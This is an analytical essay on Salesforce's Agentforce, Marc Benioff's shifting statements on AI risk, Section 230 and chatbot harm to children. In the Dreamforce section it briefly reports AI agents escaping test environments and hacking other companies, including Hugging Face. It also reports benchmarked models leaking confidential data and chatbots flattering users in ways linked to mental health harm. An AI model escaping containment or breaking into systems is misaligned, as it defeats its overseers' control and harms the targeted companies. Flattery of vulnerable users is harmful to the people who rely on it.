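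Either way, AI replaced whole jobs at Salesforce. Eighteen months earlier, Benioff had told the Davos audience that AI was not at the point of replacing human beings, and only weeks earlier he had told Kahn he couldn't see how to replace people wholesale. He can still say he was right about "wholesale", since 4,000 jobs are about a twentieth of the company. But the department that lost those jobs shrank by 44%, so AI did more than augment its staff.

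It is unclear how much of the cut was due to AI. Salesforce had already shed about a tenth of its whole workforce in early 2023, before it had agents, and Benioff, whose company sells them, has a reason to attribute a smaller payroll to agents rather than to earlier overhiring. The 17% fall in support costs that he reported to Kahn also looks small next to the 44% fall in staff.

### How reliable were the agents?

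Salesforce's own researchers produced some of the least flattering evidence. In May 2025 Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research published *CRMArena-Pro*, a test of how well language models do office work with customer records. They filled a Salesforce test system with invented company data and set 19 kinds of task in sales, service and price quotation. The model either received the whole request at once or had to get the details from a simulated user over several turns.

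The leading models completed about 58% of the tasks in the first version and about 35% in the second. They did best at following set workflows, where the top models succeeded more than 83% of the time. They showed almost no ability to recognize confidential information, and disclosed it when they should have withheld it. Telling them to be careful with it helped, but often made them worse at the tasks.

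Benioff told Kahn two months later that accuracy rose to about 90% once models had Salesforce's data. The models in the benchmark had access to the company's records and did much worse. This suggests that access to data is not enough, though it doesn't directly contradict Benioff, because the researchers tested models in a general setup rather than Agentforce as a customer would configure it, and a help site gets many easy questions. The scores are also old, and METR's measurements make it very likely that today's models would do better. But finishing more tasks would not show that they now protect confidential information.

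Late in 2025, Salesforce changed its approach in line with the benchmark results. Executives told The Information that they had been more confident in language models a year earlier, and that Agentforce was relying more on fixed rules, which do the same thing every time. One customer, the home security company Vivint, had told its agents to send a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but sometimes they didn't. The remedy was a rule that triggered the survey automatically.

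This is good engineering, and most customers would prefer it. But it also makes the product look less like a worker, because companies have used software that follows fixed rules for decades without calling it labor.

### What customers did

Salesforce reported more than 29,000 Agentforce deals by February 2026. Deals are a poor measure of use because many cost the customer nothing. Of the 18,500 closed by the previous autumn, only about 9,500 were paid. The paid deals brought in at most $57,000 a year each on average, which suggests that most buyers were running trials or giving agents one narrow job.

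In August 2026 TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported that customers doubted whether their data and their organisations were ready for agents. The headline was somewhat harsh, since the product's recurring revenue had more than doubled since the autumn. The customers' doubts are still plausible, because an agent that uses out-of-date records will give out-of-date answers.

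In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose agent answers customers' questions (Salesforce, 2026). Benioff said it would "complement Agentforce". In November the company announced a deal to buy Cresta, which also automates customer service, for a reported $2.7 billion. The combined price was about four times Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, and both companies work in customer service, which Benioff had held up as Agentforce's success. Salesforce may mainly have wanted their customers and engineers, but it would have had less reason to buy them if it had been fully satisfied with its own service agent.

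### The question of motive

Salesforce needed something new to sell, and "digital labor" was the argument for buying it. Benioff's figures also tend to err in the product's favour. The 85% sounds like a share of all inquiries, and the 30% to 50% has no stated method. This could be salesmanship, or the enthusiasm of someone who repeats the best number he has heard. But he also used the agents in Salesforce's own support department, where failures would have annoyed its customers, which is some evidence that he believed in them.

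A commercial motive also explains less about his warnings than it first seems, because Benioff had AI to sell both in January 2024, when he talked about Hiroshima, and in January 2025, when he did not. But the Einstein features he praised at Gucci advised a person, who then dealt with the customer, while Agentforce acts on its own. Fears about autonomous machines would have been much harder to fit into a pitch for Agentforce.

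## Did Benioff stop warning about AI?

Benioff gave no warning about AI on his Davos panel in January 2025, but he was warning again in January 2026, when he told the forum about children who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots and demanded a change to a particular law. This warning was far more specific than his remark about an AI Hiroshima. By September he was recommending lawsuits and self-restraint instead, and he dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

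### Davos, January 2026

At the 20 January panel on economic growth, the moderator, Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg, asked Benioff where the biggest opportunity lay, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Where Can New Growth Come From?* (2026). He said some economists thought the US economy could grow by 5% or 6% that year, with AI driving much of the growth, and he called AI "a magical technology". He then changed the subject, saying that models had coached children into suicide and that this was "maybe the darkest thing I've ever seen with technology".

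Benioff had made both of his Hiroshima remarks in response to journalists' questions, but this time nobody had asked him about danger. The claim was also much easier to check, because it concerned deaths that had already happened.

He named Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, and a *60 Minutes* television report about it. Megan Garcia had sued the company in Florida in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026, about two weeks before the panel, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families.

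The cases were settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths. Benioff's word "coach" reflects what families alleged, which no court had confirmed. Quartz (2026) connected his remarks to another lawsuit, in which Matt and Maria Raine accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of negligence and wrongful death. Their lawyer said their son had received "months of encouragement from ChatGPT".

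Benioff also said that the models are inaccurate, that people sometimes mistake them for humans, and that most computer scientists don't fully understand how they work. He said they lack context because they have no childhood and no friends, and he called the result "simulated intelligence". He joked that he was a bit of a language model himself, since he put one word after another as he spoke, but that he also had a company, friends and a relationship with his creator.

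Benioff had also made the point about childhood against AGI, but it fits better here, because a chatbot can imitate a friend without the experience that would tell a real friend when to call for help. The danger, though, comes from how convincing the imitation is, so better models could make it worse, whether or not their intelligence is "true".

His remedy was "an era of responsibility". He said that media companies such as Bloomberg and his own Time answer for what they publish but technology companies do not, so Section 230 needed to be "reshaped". When Lacqua later asked each panelist for the one policy they would introduce as a head of state, Benioff talked about how Salesforce gets humans and agents to work together, mentioned its new Slackbot, and called for "controls" to protect families and children. He didn't say what those controls would be or mention Section 230.

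Ruth Porat, the president of Alphabet and Google, replied to him on the panel. She said every technology has a downside, and that companies that failed to protect children, jobs and affordable energy "shouldn't actually have the license to pursue the upside". She accepted that protecting the most vulnerable would take some regulation, but spent most of her answer on the benefits, especially earlier detection of cancer, which she has survived twice. She mentioned neither Section 230 nor Character.AI, although Google had just agreed to settle the lawsuits. Neither she nor Benioff had said what a rule for AI should require, which made it easy for them to agree. Benioff called her answer "very true" and added that some other countries had stopped children below a certain age from using social media.

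### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot?

On the same day in Davos, Benioff said that if a language model coaches a child into suicide, the company is "not responsible because of Section 230", according to Quartz. Lawyers dispute that Section 230 protects companies in such cases.

The core of Section 230 is a 26-word sentence that bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If somebody posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the author but not the forum. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

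That definition is a problem for a company whose own model generates the text. No other user wrote the chatbot's reply, so the company seems at least partly responsible for creating it. If so, the shield doesn't apply. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same in 2023 when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the court decided the case on other grounds, as Angelo notes.

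The opposing view is that a model only recombines what other people have written, in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. Courts have applied the shield broadly. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), which Angelo describes, the court held that Facebook was not liable for algorithms that connected members of Hamas. This argument is plausible for a chatbot that summarises a web page, but much weaker for a companion app that invents affectionate replies to a teenager, because those replies did not come from another person's website.

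When Character.AI asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case, it relied mainly on free speech, not Section 230. So Benioff probably overstated how well Section 230 protects AI companies. An amendment could still help, since it would settle the question without years of litigation.

He did not propose any wording on the panel. Angelo reports that Benioff has repeatedly called for Section 230 to be abolished since 2019. Abolishing it would expose every site that hosts other people's posts to liability, whereas a short clause excluding text from a company's own model would address his complaint about chatbots. He also did not take a side on the panel in the political fight over who should regulate AI. Quartz reports that California and New York were drawing up their own rules and President Trump was trying to stop the states by executive order.

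### The commission in Geneva

Benioff also told the Davos audience that companies and organisations had to "invoke commissions" to keep AI from harming children. He pointed out that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, was in the room. Less than six months later, the two of them and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which Benioff and Kagame co-chair.

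The launch announcement, Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), lists 44 founding members. By a count of the list, 27 come from companies and eight from national governments. The members include Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic, along with Julie Sweet and Albert Bourla, who were on the Hiroshima panel with Benioff. The list does not include Unicef, the UN children's agency, or any group that works mainly on child safety.

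The AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page says the commission meets once a year, examines how people and AI agents work together, and issues "calls to action". The commission cannot make rules. It works on trust in AI, access to AI, and the use of AI on global problems. Its work on trust includes examining "the appropriate level and sources of intervention", which leaves open whether governments should intervene at all. The commission's *Strategic Overview* is closer to what Benioff said in January. It says the commission will draw on lessons from social media policy and consider how reliance on AI could affect younger people's judgment and learning.

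The commission first met on 8 July. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reported that members called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that the commission framed its priority as reaching the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Reaching them is a worthy aim and would bring many of the members new customers, but it does little for children who already talk to chatbots.

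Reactions to the commission were sceptical. In *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), Axios doubted that it would reach concrete goals and thought it might succeed most with internet access. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called it "full of Big Tech executives" and thought it might face a backlash. Tanner and colleagues saw it as part of a wider trend of company leaders sitting beside heads of state. France had invited executives from Salesforce and several AI developers to the G7 summit only weeks before.

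Benioff's January warning gained support from a different UN body, the independent scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users.

### Dreamforce, September 2026

When Dreamforce opened on 15 September, the AI industry was arguing about a much larger danger. That summer, agents from several developers had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed, as Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned because he feared AI could wipe out humanity.

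Benioff had several of the main participants on his stage. Amodei told him the industry should "recommit to transparency", invest more in safety and then set standards for everyone (Kelly, 2026, *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*). Altman described how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and called it a terrifying wake-up call. He said companies should pace development so that safety stays ahead of capability, Herrera reports, but he wanted them to regulate themselves (Martin, 2026, *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*).

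Huang disagreed with the call to slow down and said that speed and safety could go together. He also saw no need for new laws. According to ABC7 San Francisco, he said a company that isn't confident a product is safe should not release it. Following that advice would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible had escaped from a test.

The debate took place during a sales event. Albertson (2026) wrote in *AI progress and responsibility* that Amodei's and Huang's appearances were meant to promote new Salesforce products. The products extended the company's work with Claude and with Koa, a model built on Nvidia's technology.

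Speaking to Herrera that afternoon, Benioff dismissed the concern that AI could wipe out humanity. He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies, and said the responsibility lay largely with the companies themselves. He said they should look ahead to prevent harm instead of making excuses afterwards, and rank their values so they know which comes first in a conflict. He also proposed a list like the Fortune 500 that would rank companies by their ethics.

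The one legal remedy he proposed was product liability, which he compared to how the law treats car makers when a vehicle malfunctions. It lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. This has an advantage over waiting for Congress to change Section 230, because a person can claim that a chatbot's design is dangerous without treating the company as the publisher of somebody else's words. The judge in Garcia's case allowed product liability claims about defects in the Character.AI app, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

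But product liability doesn't deliver what Benioff asked for. He told Herrera that companies must answer for their technology "before people are hurt", and a lawsuit normally begins afterward. Liability prevents harm only if the prospect of paying makes a company more careful. That might work well for a companion app, but it works badly for a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay. Car makers also face government safety standards and recalls, which Benioff's comparison leaves out.

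Benioff argued for self-restraint because, he said, "only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab". If so, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is restraining itself, which is usually a reason for mandatory disclosure or outside inspection.

He was just as cautious when ABC7 San Francisco asked him about Huang's opposition to new laws. He called it "a very fluid moment", referred to people's "political orientations", and said, "we already have regulations around the models". Quartz reported that in January he had said the harm done by "fully unregulated" social media was happening again with AI. Trump had signed an order on advanced models in June, but Tanner and colleagues say its framework is voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

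Politics may explain some of this caution. Trump had called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated the weekend before the conference. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on 9 October Benioff announced on X that "the era of Super Intelligence is here" and that AIForce was now SIForce. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump's push* that the order doesn't apply to private companies. Heer (2026) called the renaming "truly spineless" in *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies*. It is hard to see a technical reason for the new name, since Benioff had said nine months earlier that these models only simulated intelligence. If he renamed the product to suit Trump, he also has a reason not to call for regulation that Trump opposes.

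### Who would bear the cost?

Benioff's remedies would fall mainly on companies that make models and consumer chatbots. Salesforce sells agents that answer questions about orders and refunds, and it has no companion app for teenagers. A customer could still sue over harmful advice from an Agentforce agent, but Salesforce faces much less risk than a company that holds millions of private conversations with young people. Stricter rules could even help Salesforce, which has long marketed trust as its advantage. But Salesforce also owns stakes in model developers, including Anthropic, which would bear some of the cost.

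Self-interest is a weaker explanation for his concern about children. Families had described the harm in detail in their lawsuits, and in June the G7 leaders had called for AI systems suited to the user's age, according to Tanner and colleagues. Benioff had made the same case about social media for years. At Davos in 2018, long before Salesforce had AI agents to sell, he said that governments should regulate Facebook like the cigarette industry. This doesn't rule out self-interest, because Facebook was another company's product too.

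Salesforce's conduct in court fits poorly with Benioff's campaign against Section 230. Victims of sex trafficking sued Salesforce for selling software to Backpage, a classified advertising site where traffickers had advertised them, and the company invoked Section 230 in its defence. Federal appeals courts rejected that defence in *G.G. v. Salesforce.com* (2023) and *A.B. v. Salesforce.com* (2024). Lawyers tend to raise every defence they have, so Salesforce's use of the law is weak evidence of what Benioff believes. But he was calling for the law's abolition while his company was claiming its protection, which is some evidence that he meant it.
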